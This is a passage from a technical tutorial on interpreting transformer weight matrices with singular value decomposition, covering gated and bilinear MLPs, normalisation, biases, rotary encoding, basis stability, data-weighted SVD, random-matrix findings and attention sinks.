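The output matrix W_out has d rows and one column per neuron. With d = 4096 and 16,384 neurons, its right singular vectors have 16,384 entries each, so we can't take their dot product with h, which has only 4,096. They can instead be compared with the vector of neuron outputs f(z), after the nonlinearity. The left singular vectors of W_out do have 4,096 entries, but the dot product of h with one of them gives the component of h along a direction the MLP writes to, not one it reads from. The null space of W_out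 has at least 12,288 dimensions, so many different patterns of neuron outputs produce the same update.

The right singular vectors of W_out are orthogonal to each other, and two orthogonal vectors cannot both have only positive entries. Most of these singular vectors therefore have entries of both signs. With ReLU, the neurons' outputs are never negative, so no text can produce outputs that consist of just one such vector.

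Multiplying W_out by W_in, as we did with the head's matrices, would ignore f. There is also much less of the freedom that made multiplication necessary in attention, because neurons form a privileged basis. When f is ReLU, we can still double a row of W_in and its bias and halve the matching column of W_out without changing the function the MLP computes, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). This generally changes the singular vectors of both matrices, so the function a ReLU MLP computes does not determine them.

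### Gated and bilinear MLPs

Llama-type models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices and multiplies their results neuron by neuron:

output = W_out( f(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_gate and W_up each have a singular basis for the same hidden state, and the two bases generally differ. A neuron's output is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates in the W_up basis, multiplied by a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of its coordinates in the W_gate basis. A large coordinate in the W_up basis can therefore have little effect on a neuron's output because the gate is near zero.

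The rescaling argument is stronger for gated MLPs than for ReLU ones. Since W_up acts linearly, we can multiply any of its rows by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of W_out by the same number without changing the MLP's output, whatever the activation function f is. Anyone who reports singular vectors of W_up from a Llama-type model should say how they fixed this scale, for instance by giving every column of W_out length 1.

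Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study what happens if one drops f and keeps the multiplication. Let neuron a have the rows wₐ and gₐ in its two input matrices. Its output is then

(wₐᵀh)(gₐᵀh) = hᵀ(wₐgₐᵀ)h

so a matrix, which they call the interaction matrix, describes how each pair of entries of h contributes. For a chosen output direction, such as the row of the unembedding matrix for one token, one adds up these matrices, each weighted by how much the neuron writes along that direction. The result is a single d × d matrix Q, and the MLP's output along the chosen direction is hᵀQh.

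Because the same h appears on both sides, only the symmetric part (Q + Qᵀ)/2 matters. The remainder, (Q − Qᵀ)/2, always gives zero. A symmetric matrix has orthonormal eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so the output is

hᵀQh = λ₁(e₁ᵀh)² + λ₂(e₂ᵀh)² + …

This form has no cross terms, so it closely parallels the singular reduction, with squared coordinates in place of plain ones. The singular values of the symmetric part are only the absolute values |λᵢ|, so they don't show whether a direction raises or lowers the output.

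A single neuron with w = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1) shows why the symmetric part is the right one to decompose. Its output is h₁h₂, the product of the two entries of h. The SVD of wgᵀ just returns w and g. The symmetric part has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, so h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)². Each term is the same for h and −h, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its opposite.

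The basis depends on the chosen output direction, so the method needs a list of directions in advance. Pearce and colleagues also describe a version that needs no list. They flatten all the interaction matrices into one matrix with a row per output dimension and d² columns, then take its SVD. Each right singular vector can be reshaped into a d × d interaction matrix and split into eigenvectors.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In a language model, Pearce and colleagues traced a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not". The method is exact only for MLPs without the nonlinearity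 f, so the eigenvectors do not exactly describe an existing Llama model, whose gate contains f. They propose replacing standard layers with bilinear ones, which omit f, and report equal loss for equal training time and slightly worse loss for equal data.

### The unembedding matrix

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so W_U may have no null space. In that case, every direction of the final hidden state can affect some logit.

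A change in the logits may not change the probabilities, since softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens whose rows in W_U are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first singular direction is (1, 0), with σ₁ = √18 ≈ 4.24. This direction has the largest singular value but no effect on the prediction, because it adds three times the first entry of h to both logits. The second direction is (0, 1), with σ₂ = √2 ≈ 1.41, and it alone determines which token is more likely.

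We can avoid this by centring W_U, which means subtracting each column's mean over the vocabulary. In the example this leaves the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), with (0, 1) as the only read direction. Centring never changes a probability, but it usually changes the singular vectors, so we use the raw matrix for logits and the centred one for comparisons between tokens.

### Layer normalisation

The first section said that W stands for a matrix with the normalisation gains folded in. Written out, layer normalisation followed by W gives

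W(GCh/s + b) = (1/s)WGCh + Wb

where C subtracts the mean of the entries, G is the diagonal matrix of gains, s is the standard deviation of the entries of h (plus a tiny constant for numerical safety), and b is the learned bias. The matrix to decompose is WGC. For RMSNorm, C and b drop out and s is the root mean square.

Decomposing W alone gives directions in the space after the gains. If vᵢ is a right singular vector of W, the vector that acts on the residual stream is CGvᵢ. These vectors are generally neither orthogonal nor of unit length. The gains also have the same freedom as A did in attention. Doubling the first gain and its bias while halving the first column of every matrix that follows changes the SVD of W but leaves WGC and the model unchanged. With layer normalisation, every read direction of WGC with a nonzero singular value is orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), because C maps that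 vector to zero.

The divisor s remains outside WGC and differs from token to token, so it affects comparisons between tokens. For the OV matrix, each attended token has its own divisor. An attention score contains one divisor for the query token and one for the key token. The query's divisor sharpens or flattens the whole row of attention weights, and the keys' divisors can change which key gets the most weight.

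The divisor also depends on h, so changing one coordinate can rescale every contribution. In the earlier example, h = (1, −3, 7) has squared length 59. Doubling c₁ raises this to 65, so with RMSNorm in front of W, all the other contributions are multiplied by √(59/65), a decrease of about 5%. The first contribution grows by a factor of about 1.91, not 2. In a real hidden state with thousands of coordinates, a modest change to one of them usually has a smaller effect on the other contributions, but a large change can alter them all noticeably.

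### Biases

Ahmad and colleagues append a constant 1 to the hidden state and add b to W as an extra column, which turns Wh + b into a single matrix product. They do this for every matrix in a layer and use the enlarged matrices in their experiments with masks on singular directions. The QK matrix gains both a row and a column. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) decompose the resulting 769 × 769 matrices for GPT-2 small. The rank of each matrix is still at most 64, the head size.

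The output is exact, but the constant 1 is a choice. We could append t and use the column b/t, for any non-zero t, and get the same output. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let b = (0, 3):

| Appended constant | Rows of the enlarged matrix | First read direction | Second read direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3)/√10, σ₁ ≈ 3.16 | (1, 0, 0), σ₂ = 2 |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0), σ₁ = 2 | (0, 1, 1)/√2, σ₂ ≈ 1.41 |

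Both versions compute (2h₁, h₂ + 3), but a different direction comes first in each. In the first version, 90% of the squared length of the top read direction is on the appended constant. When we drop the last entry to return to the space of hidden states, the vectors no longer have length 1 and are generally not orthogonal. After normalisation, the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, which is some reason to use a constant of 1, but it doesn't rule out other constants.

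Some biases in attention have no effect on the attention weights, yet still influence the enlarged SVD. Expanding the score gives

(W_Qh_q + b_Q)ᵀ(W_Kh_k + b_K) = (W_Qh_q + b_Q)ᵀW_Kh_k + (W_Qh_q + b_Q)ᵀb_K

Without rotary encoding, softmax removes the last term because it does not depend on the key token. Setting b_K to zero would then change the enlarged QK matrix but not the attention weights. The value bias is similarly redundant. Attention weights sum to one, so it always adds W_O b_V to the head's output, and one could move this vector into the output bias b_O. Each layer has only one b_O, so Ahmad and colleagues divide it equally among the heads. Any other division would produce the same layer output but different singular vectors.

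Decomposing W and keeping the bias separate is simpler. The output's coordinate along uᵢ is then σᵢcᵢ + uᵢᵀb, and any part of b outside the span of the write directions is added to every output as a fixed vector. The read directions stay orthonormal and don't depend on an arbitrary constant. This approach is less convenient for an experiment that needs the singular directions to include the bias.

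### Rotary position encoding

Llama and Pythia models encode position by rotating queries and keys before taking their dot product. The method, called rotary position encoding or RoPE, groups the entries of a query into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own frequency, so some turn quickly from one token to the next and others hardly turn at all. Let R_p be the rotation at position p. For a query at position s and a key at position t, the score is

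(R_sW_Qh_q)ᵀ(R_tW_Kh_k) = h_qᵀW_QᵀR_sᵀR_tW_Kh_k

as *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) derives. R_sᵀR_t depends only on Δ = t − s, so we can write it as R(Δ). A head thus has a family of QK matrices W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, one for each distance between tokens, and W_QᵀW_K is the member for distance zero.

Sanyal and colleagues point out that the rotation acts after the projection, so at any distance it cannot raise the rank above the head size or make a head read a direction that W_Q or W_K ignores. But within the subspaces that W_Q and W_K do read, both the singular vectors and the singular values can change a great deal with distance. Suppose a head of size 2 has W_Q with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). At distance zero, the QK matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). Its top singular value is 3, and the corresponding singular vectors pair the second entry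 of the query token with the second entry of the key token. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the matrix has rows (0, −6) and (1, 0). The top singular value is now 6, and its singular vectors pair the first entry of the query token with the second entry of the key token, with a negative sign.

At other angles, the matrix is the first of these times the cosine of the angle plus the second times the sine. A larger head has a cosine part and a sine part for each frequency, and the matrix for distance zero contains only the cosine parts. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds that the missing sine parts make a head treat a distance forwards differently from the same distance backwards. The paper also describes a test that shuffles the rotated entries of queries and keys in the same way. This leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged but assigns the entries to different pairs and frequencies,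 so two heads can have the same matrix at distance zero and attend differently at every other distance. Llama rotates all of the entries, but Pythia rotates only some, so part of Pythia's QK matrix doesn't depend on distance.

Rotary encoding also restricts the matrices A that leave every score unchanged. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention* shows that A can only rotate and rescale within each pair of dimensions. For a head of size 128, this leaves 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. A can still stretch one pair in W_Q and shrink it in W_K, which can change the singular vectors of the separate matrices, so the reason for multiplying them first still applies. The OV matrix is unaffected because RoPE does not rotate values.

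Most recent work on these models decomposes the matrix for distance zero. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* analyses Llama 3.2-1B with a score formula that omits the rotation, so it is exact only when a token attends to itself. Franco and colleagues give some evidence that this approximation can be good. They trained a toy model with RoPE to attend to certain pairs of features, and the singular vectors for distance zero aligned with those features. The model put features whose effect did not depend on position into the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, where R(Δ) stays close to the identity over the experiment's 16 positions. If heads in real models do the same, the matrix for distance zero should work well for heads that match content but poorly for heads that attend to a particular position.

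Sanyal and colleagues say they use the matrix for distance zero in Llama-2-7B as a proxy. After choosing which singular directions to keep, they replace W_Q and W_K with new matrices built from those directions, then apply the usual rotation. Even if every direction is kept, the new matrices have the form AW_Q and A⁻ᵀW_K, where A generally does not commute with the rotation, so the scores change at every distance except zero. Their error bound misses this change because it assumes that the rotation acts in the head's original coordinates. Projecting the hidden states onto the chosen directions and keeping the original W_Q and W_K would satisfy that assumption.

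Their results do not settle how much this matters. Truncating layers 8 to 11, which their method had flagged as redundant, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard text collection from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. They argue that a proxy that failed under rotation would have done damage in both cases. But the model may depend less on the attention scores in layers 8 to 11, and they did not compare their truncation with one that treats the rotation exactly.

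An exact alternative is to move the rotation into the hidden states, so that each head needs only one QK matrix. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called ACC++, applied to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. If W_Q has full rank, one way to move the rotation is to replace the query token's h with W_Q⁺R_sW_Qh, where W_Q⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_Q and satisfies W_QW_Q⁺ = I. Multiplying the new vector by W_Q gives the rotated query, R_sW_Qh. The same construction with W_K and R_t handles the key token.

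The scores are then exact at every distance, but the singular coordinates describe the transformed vectors, not h. Because this construction transforms each vector using its token's own position, the coordinates also depend on where the text begins. Suppose, again in the head of size 2, that a query and a key are both (1, 0) after rotation. Their score is 1, and all of it comes from the singular direction with σ = 2. If we insert enough text before both tokens to rotate them by another quarter turn, both become (0, 1). The score is still 1, but all of it now comes from the direction with σ = 3. Putting the whole relative rotation R(Δ) into the key token removes this dependence, but requires a different transformed key for every query that attends to it.

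## How gaps, coordinates and data affect the basis

A small change to a matrix W sometimes rotates its right singular basis by a large angle. The basis also depends on how we measure the length of a hidden state, but not on which hidden states the model produces. It can still look like the natural choice for a given W, because W maps the vectors of almost no other orthonormal basis to orthogonal outputs.

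### Signs, ties and near-ties

The signs of vᵢ and uᵢ can flip together, so a matrix of rank r with r distinct positive singular values has 2ʳ equally valid sets of singular vectors, and which one we get depends on the software. To compare a direction across two training checkpoints, we need the absolute value of the cosine, because a cosine of −1 is also a perfect match.

Equal singular values leave much more freedom. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. Put v₁ and v₂ side by side as the columns of a matrix V₂, and u₁ and u₂ as the columns of U₂. Their part of W is σU₂V₂ᵀ. For any 2 × 2 rotation R,

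σU₂V₂ᵀ = σU₂RRᵀV₂ᵀ = σ(U₂R)(V₂R)ᵀ

so the columns of V₂R and U₂R are singular vectors too. W determines the plane that v₁ and v₂ span, but not the axes within it.

For example, let W = 2I, which doubles every two-dimensional vector, and let h = (3, 4). The standard basis and the basis (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) are both singular bases of W. In the standard basis, the two directions contribute (6, 0) and (0, 8) to Wh. In the second basis, the coordinates of h are 5 and 0, so the first direction contributes all of Wh = (6, 8). Whether h involves one singular direction or two therefore depends on which basis we pick.

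Exact ties almost never occur in a trained matrix, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Take a symmetric matrix with a and b on the diagonal, a > b, and a small number e in both off-diagonal positions. Its eigenvectors are at an angle θ to the axes, where tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b), and if both eigenvalues are positive they are also its singular vectors. With e = 0.01, the result depends heavily on the gap:

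| | diag(1.01, 1.00) | diag(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between singular values | 0.01 | 1 |
| Singular values after adding 0.01 off the diagonal | 1.016 and 0.994 | 2.0001 and 0.9999 |
| Turn of the singular basis | about 32° | about 0.6° |

Before the change, the first matrix maps the hidden state (1, 0) to (1.01, 0), and the whole output comes from one singular direction. After the change, the two singular directions contribute about (0.74, 0.45) and (0.27, −0.44), which add up to (1.01, 0.01). The output has hardly moved, but its description in terms of singular directions would be quite different.

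The same dependence on gaps holds for any matrix. If we add a small matrix E to W, then to first order vᵢ turns towards vⱼ by the angle

(σᵢuᵢᵀEvⱼ + σⱼuⱼᵀEvᵢ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

The denominator is (σᵢ − σⱼ)(σᵢ + σⱼ), so a small gap produces a large angle. For diag(2, 1) the formula gives 0.03/3 = 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees. For diag(1.01, 1.00) it gives 1 radian, which is too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

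Per-Åke Wedin proved an exact bound, which extends a theorem of Chandler Davis and William Kahan about eigenvectors. Let ‖E‖ be the spectral norm of the change, and suppose it is smaller than σ₁ − σ₂. Then the angle θ between the old and new v₁ satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖E‖)

and the same holds for u₁. For diag(2, 1) this allows at most 0.58 degrees, which is close to the true value. For diag(1.01, 1.00) the gap equals ‖E‖, so the theorem gives no bound at all. A similar bound holds for the whole space spanned by v₁ to vₖ, with σₖ − σₖ₊₁ as the gap. A group of directions can therefore be stable even when its members are not.

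John Wentworth raised this objection in a comment on early work that interpreted the singular vectors of OV matrices in GPT-2 medium. In the plot of one head's singular values, nearly all looked close to either 10 or 0. If they are, the matrix is approximately a multiple of a projection, and a little noise would thoroughly mix the singular vectors. Only the subspaces that the head reads from and writes to would then be meaningful.

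The reply was that the plot was misleading. An OV matrix in this model has rank 64, and on a logarithmic scale the sudden drop after the 64th singular value made the earlier values look nearly flat. A new plot, cut off at 64, showed a roughly exponential decay down to about 0.6, with no value very close to its neighbours. This answers the strongest version of the objection. Still, if 64 values fall evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. A change to W with a norm of about 4% of σᵢ could then mix vᵢ with its neighbour. Rounding errors are much smaller than this, but changes from further training may not be.

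Larger matrices have more closely spaced singular values. The 4,096 singular values of a 4096 × 4096 matrix all lie between zero and σ₁, so the average gap is about 0.02% of σ₁. Anyone who interprets the 700th singular vector of such a matrix should report the gaps on either side of it, or add a little noise to W and check that the vector stays nearly the same. If it doesn't, it makes more sense to interpret the subspace spanned by the vector and its neighbours.

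### The choice of length

Even when the gaps between singular values are wide, the basis depends on the coordinate system used for the hidden state. For any invertible d × d matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. When A is a rotation, WA⁻¹ = UΣ(AV)ᵀ, so the read directions rotate with the hidden states and every coordinate cᵢ keeps its value. Other choices of A generally change both the read directions and the singular values.

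If W is square and invertible, we can even choose A = W, which makes WA⁻¹ the identity. All its singular values are then 1, so every orthonormal basis is a singular basis. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps (1, −3) to (3, −11). In the new units, the hidden state is already (3, −11), and the identity leaves it unchanged. The output is the same in both cases, but only the original matrix stretches one direction more than all others.

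Changing coordinates from h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, can change the singular basis of W because a linear map does not define length or right angles. Measuring ordinary length in the new coordinates gives the original h the length √(hᵀAᵀAh). An SVD therefore describes W together with one definition of length for inputs and another for outputs. The rank of W and the set of hidden states it maps to zero depend on neither definition. The eigenvalues of an OV matrix M also stay the same. M both reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so it becomes AMA⁻¹, and if Mx = λx then AMA⁻¹(Ax) = λAx.

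One reply is that a transformer does define length, because its normalisation layers use it. If we replaced each hidden state h with Ah, for some matrix A, RMSNorm would divide by a number that depends on the length of Ah instead of h. The model would then compute something different unless A preserved length up to a constant factor. Rotations preserve length, so we can still apply them. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) suggests rotating a model so that the entries of its hidden states match the read directions of its unembedding matrix.

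Normalisation rules out such changes as exact symmetries, but many of them remain very good approximate ones. If A doubles the component of h along vᵢ and leaves the rest alone, then WA⁻¹ has the singular value σᵢ/2 in place of σᵢ. If that component accounts for an average share of the squared length, 1/4096, doubling it multiplies the squared length by 1 + 3/4096, and the divisor rises by less than 0.04%. The model therefore computes almost the same function, even though one singular value has halved.

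The argument also covers only the residual stream. Neuron inputs and logits usually don't pass through a normalisation layer, so we need a different reason to use ordinary length on the output side of W_in and W_U.

Training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some of the equivalent sets of weights over others. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, and replacing W with WA⁻¹ can change this sum. This may explain why a model ended up with particular singular values, but it doesn't make them a measure of importance.

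### Stretch and typical contribution

A singular value is the same whether or not hidden states have much of a component along its read direction. Suppose the first two singular values are 10 and 1, and typical coordinates are 0.1 and 5:

| Direction | Singular value | Typical coordinate | Size of contribution | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₂ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

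The second direction contributes five times as much as the first, although its singular value is ten times smaller. To measure this over many texts, let E stand for the average over the hidden states that reach W. Averaging the norm identity gives

E‖Wh‖² = σ₁²E[c₁²] + … + σᵣ²E[cᵣ²]

so σᵢ²E[cᵢ²] is the average contribution of direction i to the output's squared length. If C = E[hhᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the hidden states, then E[cᵢ²] = vᵢᵀCvᵢ. Only if E[cᵢ²] is the same in every direction does the average contribution rank the directions as the singular values do in all cases.

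This average can mislead in two ways. If the second coordinate is 5 on every token, it contributes the constant vector 5u₂, which works like a bias and carries no information about the text. The mean square E[cᵢ²] is the variance of cᵢ plus the square of its mean, so we should use the variance alone to measure what changes from token to token. An average also hides rare events. A coordinate that is 100 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere has the same mean square as one that is always 1 or −1.

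### A basis that takes the data into account

Principal component analysis (PCA) of the hidden states has the opposite limitation, because it does not use W. Its directions are usually the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, or of C if we don't subtract the mean first. The coordinates along two different eigenvectors eᵢ and eⱼ have an average product of zero over the data. But the outputs Weᵢ and Weⱼ are generally not orthogonal, and the direction with the largest variance could even lie in the null space of W.

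We can combine the two by asking a practical question. If we replace W with a matrix B of rank k, which B gives the smallest average error on real hidden states? For any matrix M,

E‖Mh‖² = tr(MCMᵀ) = ‖MC^(1/2)‖²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is C, and the norm on the right is the Frobenius norm. Putting M = W − B turns the average error into the distance between WC^(1/2) and BC^(1/2). By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best choice of BC^(1/2) is the truncated SVD of WC^(1/2), so WC^(1/2) is the matrix to decompose.

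Write this decomposition as WC^(1/2) = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …. If C is invertible, then

Wh = WC^(1/2)C^(−1/2)h = s₁a₁p₁ + s₂a₂p₂ + …, with aᵢ = qᵢᵀC^(−1/2)h

The average of aᵢaⱼ is qᵢᵀC^(−1/2)CC^(−1/2)qⱼ = qᵢᵀqⱼ, which is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate therefore has a mean square of 1, and sᵢ² is the average contribution of its term. However, the vectors C^(−1/2)qᵢ, whose dot products with h give the coordinates, are usually not orthogonal.

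| Basis | Coordinates have average product zero | Outputs are orthogonal | Reading vectors are orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right singular vectors of W | usually not | yes | yes |
| Principal components of h | yes | usually not | yes |
| Data-weighted SVD | yes | yes | usually not |

The difference is largest when coordinates vary together. Let W = diag(10, 1), and suppose every hidden state is a multiple of (0.1, 5). Every output is then a multiple of (1, 5). Keeping only the top singular direction of W gives (1, 0) and loses 25/26 of the squared length, or about 96%. The data-weighted SVD has a single term and loses nothing. (C is not invertible here, so C^(−1/2) has to be a pseudo-inverse.)

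The weighting also removes the dependence on the units of h. If h becomes Ah, then W becomes WA⁻¹ and C becomes ACAᵀ, so WA⁻¹ACAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀWᵀ is still WCWᵀ. This is the second-moment matrix of the outputs, with eigenvalues sᵢ² and eigenvectors pᵢ. The data-weighted SVD is therefore an uncentred PCA of the outputs, mapped back to the inputs. We still have to choose a definition of length for the outputs, and now also a collection of texts, because C will be different for Python code and for French novels. The smallest eigenvalues of C are hard to estimate from a limited sample, and C^(−1/2) magnifies the errors in them.

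### Small singular values in trained models

This compromise would be unnecessary if a weight matrix's right singular vectors were also principal components of its inputs. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested how far this is true in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. It first compared the weight matrices' singular values with those of random matrices. *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) describes the general method, which is to choose a random ensemble containing none of the information sought, calculate how likely an observation would be under it, and reject this null model if the observation is too unlikely.

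The null model here is a matrix with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation s. If it has m rows and n columns, with m ≤ n, and both are large, its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

For a square matrix, the law's lower limit is zero, so no singular value can fall below it. For BERT's MLP input matrix, with dimensions of 768 and 3,072, the limits are about 28s and 83s, and a trained matrix can have singular values below the lower limit or above the upper one. The singular values of weight matrices generally lie within the limits at the start of training, so Staats and colleagues treat values outside them as signs of learning.

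They then compared the read directions with the eigenvectors of the centred covariance of the matrix's inputs. For each vₖ, they recorded its largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. (The formula as printed has no absolute value, though it needs one because both signs are arbitrary.) Finally, they sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the rise in perplexity. For Pythia, the three tests broadly agree:

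| Matrix in Pythia | Departures from the law | Overlap with input covariance, block 10 | Damage from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | large values | high for large values | greatest for the largest tenth, then declining |
| Attention output | few | negligible | mostly from the largest tenth |
| MLP input and output | both ends | high at both ends | greatest for the largest tenth, but the smallest tenth matters more than the middle |

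In BERT's MLP input matrix, the overlaps at both ends of the spectrum exceed 0.5, well above the best match of about 0.12 expected for a random direction in 768 dimensions. The vectors are still far from identical, since a cosine of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of a vector's squared length. The pattern also varies between blocks. In block 15 of Pythia, the largest singular vectors of the attention output matrix show overlap, but the small singular vectors of the MLP output matrix do not.

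After 1,000 updates of Pythia's training, the directions with large singular values already overlapped with the covariance in every matrix type. In the MLP matrices, the directions with small singular values gained most of their overlap much later. Some early alignment is expected, because each gradient update to W is a sum of terms whose read vectors are the inputs.

The overlap alone does not show that directions with small singular values contribute much. It uses the best match among all the eigenvectors, regardless of their variance, so a singular vector with a small singular value could match a direction along which inputs hardly vary. The removal experiment is better evidence, because deleting the smallest tenth of the MLP singular values does more harm than deleting larger values from the middle. Either the inputs have larger coordinates along the directions with the smallest values,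 or later layers are more sensitive to the outputs those directions produce. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but both are reasons not to rank directions by singular value alone.

Staats and colleagues make a stronger claim, that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. But a model that loses these values before fine-tuning can compensate during training, so the comparison doesn't show that they were unimportant before. Removing them also made Pythia worse, though it had not been fine-tuned. Staats and colleagues also warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model could erase its alignment, but BoolQ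 tests only question answering. The abstract of *Small Singular Values Matter*, as published at NeurIPS in 2025, claims only that the smallest tenth "can be the third most influential" after fine-tuning. It also proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones.

In an earlier paper, *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), the same three researchers found that the spacing between neighbouring singular values in trained networks matched the random prediction very well, except at the top of the spectrum. They concluded that learned information might sit only in the largest singular values and their vectors. The results for transformers suggest that it also sits at the lower end of the spectrum, at least in some matrices.

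A direction that agrees with the random baseline can still be needed by the network. Staats and colleagues trained small image classifiers in a regime where the weights barely move from their random starting values, and compared them with normally trained ones. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values hardly affected the normal network but clearly damaged the other. In a second test, they froze the first two layers at their random values and trained the rest, and the network reached 46% accuracy. Setting 80% of the total of the singular values in those two layers to zero reduced accuracy to random guessing, because the later layers had learned to rely on details of the random matrices. The same change reduced a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

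The baseline is also specific to the matrices they studied. They decomposed the query and key matrices separately, and the singular values of these matrices can change without changing any attention score. A departure from the Marchenko-Pastur law in W_Q is therefore evidence about how training changed W_Q, but not direct evidence about what the head computes. The QK matrix avoids this problem, but it is a product of two matrices, and a product of two random matrices does not follow the law. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* shows that the squared singular values of the attention matrix, the table of attention weights between tokens, also deviate from the law in an idealised setting.

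### Directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads

A direction can also matter because a different matrix reads it. Cancedda's experiments with the unembedding matrix W_U of the Llama 2 models are an early demonstration. The spectrum of W_U has one large singular value, then a long, fairly flat stretch that falls off only at the very end. Because so many singular values are nearly equal, individual singular vectors would be poor units. Cancedda divided them into 20 bands of 5% each, from the largest singular values to the smallest, and called the last band "dark" because it has so little effect on the logits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, where d = 5120, each band contains 256 directions.

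He initially guessed that models use the dark directions to store information about the whole text without disturbing the next prediction. To test this, he filtered bands out of the hidden states, or out of the output of one MLP at a time, and measured the model's loss on 405 English prompts. For the MLP in layer 3 of the 13B model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through, which indicates that the model uses what this MLP writes there.

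The dark directions turned out to support the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put most of their weight on the first token. A head's weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In the 13B model, the layer-3 MLP adds a very long vector, which lies almost entirely in the dark directions, to the hidden state of the first token. Later heads attend to that token when they need a sink. The last few layers erase the vector before the model makes its prediction.

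Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Cancedda replaced the filtered components with the corresponding ones from a different text instead of deleting them. This changed every hidden state except the first token's, because the first token is the same in every text and cannot attend to later ones. The sudden improvement from including the last 5% disappeared. In the second, he filtered only the first token, and the improvement returned. So the dark band matters mainly because of what it holds at the first token.

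The model can do without many of the other directions if the sink is preserved. Keeping the dark band and removing another 25% of the directions after layer 12, from the lower part of the spectrum, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda counts this as a low loss, although perplexity rises by about 31%. The contrast is clearer in the generated text. With 10% of the directions removed after layer 3, the model still wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears if the filter preserved the sink, but it produced strings of repeated fragments when a filter of comparable width removed the dark part.

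The order of W_U's singular values is therefore a poor guide to which directions the model needs in the hidden state. The directions just above the dark band have larger singular values than those inside it, but removing them harms the model much less. A small singular value means only that W_U reads a direction weakly. Attention heads in the intervening layers still depend on the dark band, which they read through their own matrices.

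In these models, a few tokens besides the first also attract attention from many later ones, and from about layer 13 their hidden states have an unusually large dark component. But these hidden states are nearly orthogonal to that of the first token, so it is unclear whether the tokens serve as extra sinks. Cancedda studied only pretrained Llama 2 models, using small samples of English text and code, and other models may implement attention sinks in other directions.

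## Naming singular directions by tokens and texts

A singular direction in the space of hidden states is a column of d numbers, and its relation to language isn't clear from the numbers alone. Researchers label such directions in two ways. They multiply the direction by the unembedding matrix and read the tokens with the highest scores, or they run the model on many texts and collect the passages where the hidden state has a large coordinate along the direction. With either method, the tokens or passages often seem to share a topic, such as animals or holidays. Concluding that the matrix handles that topic requires several further assumptions, which differ between the two methods.

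### Reading the top tokens

For a write direction uᵢ, the first method computes W_U uᵢ, which has one entry per vocabulary item, and lists the tokens with the ten or twenty largest entries. The contribution σᵢcᵢuᵢ adds σᵢcᵢW_U uᵢ to the logits, up to the final normalisation's divisor, so if cᵢ is positive, the listed tokens are those whose logits the direction raises most. This covers only the direct path to the output. Later layers also take the contribution as input and may cancel or change it, and an early matrix has more layers after it.

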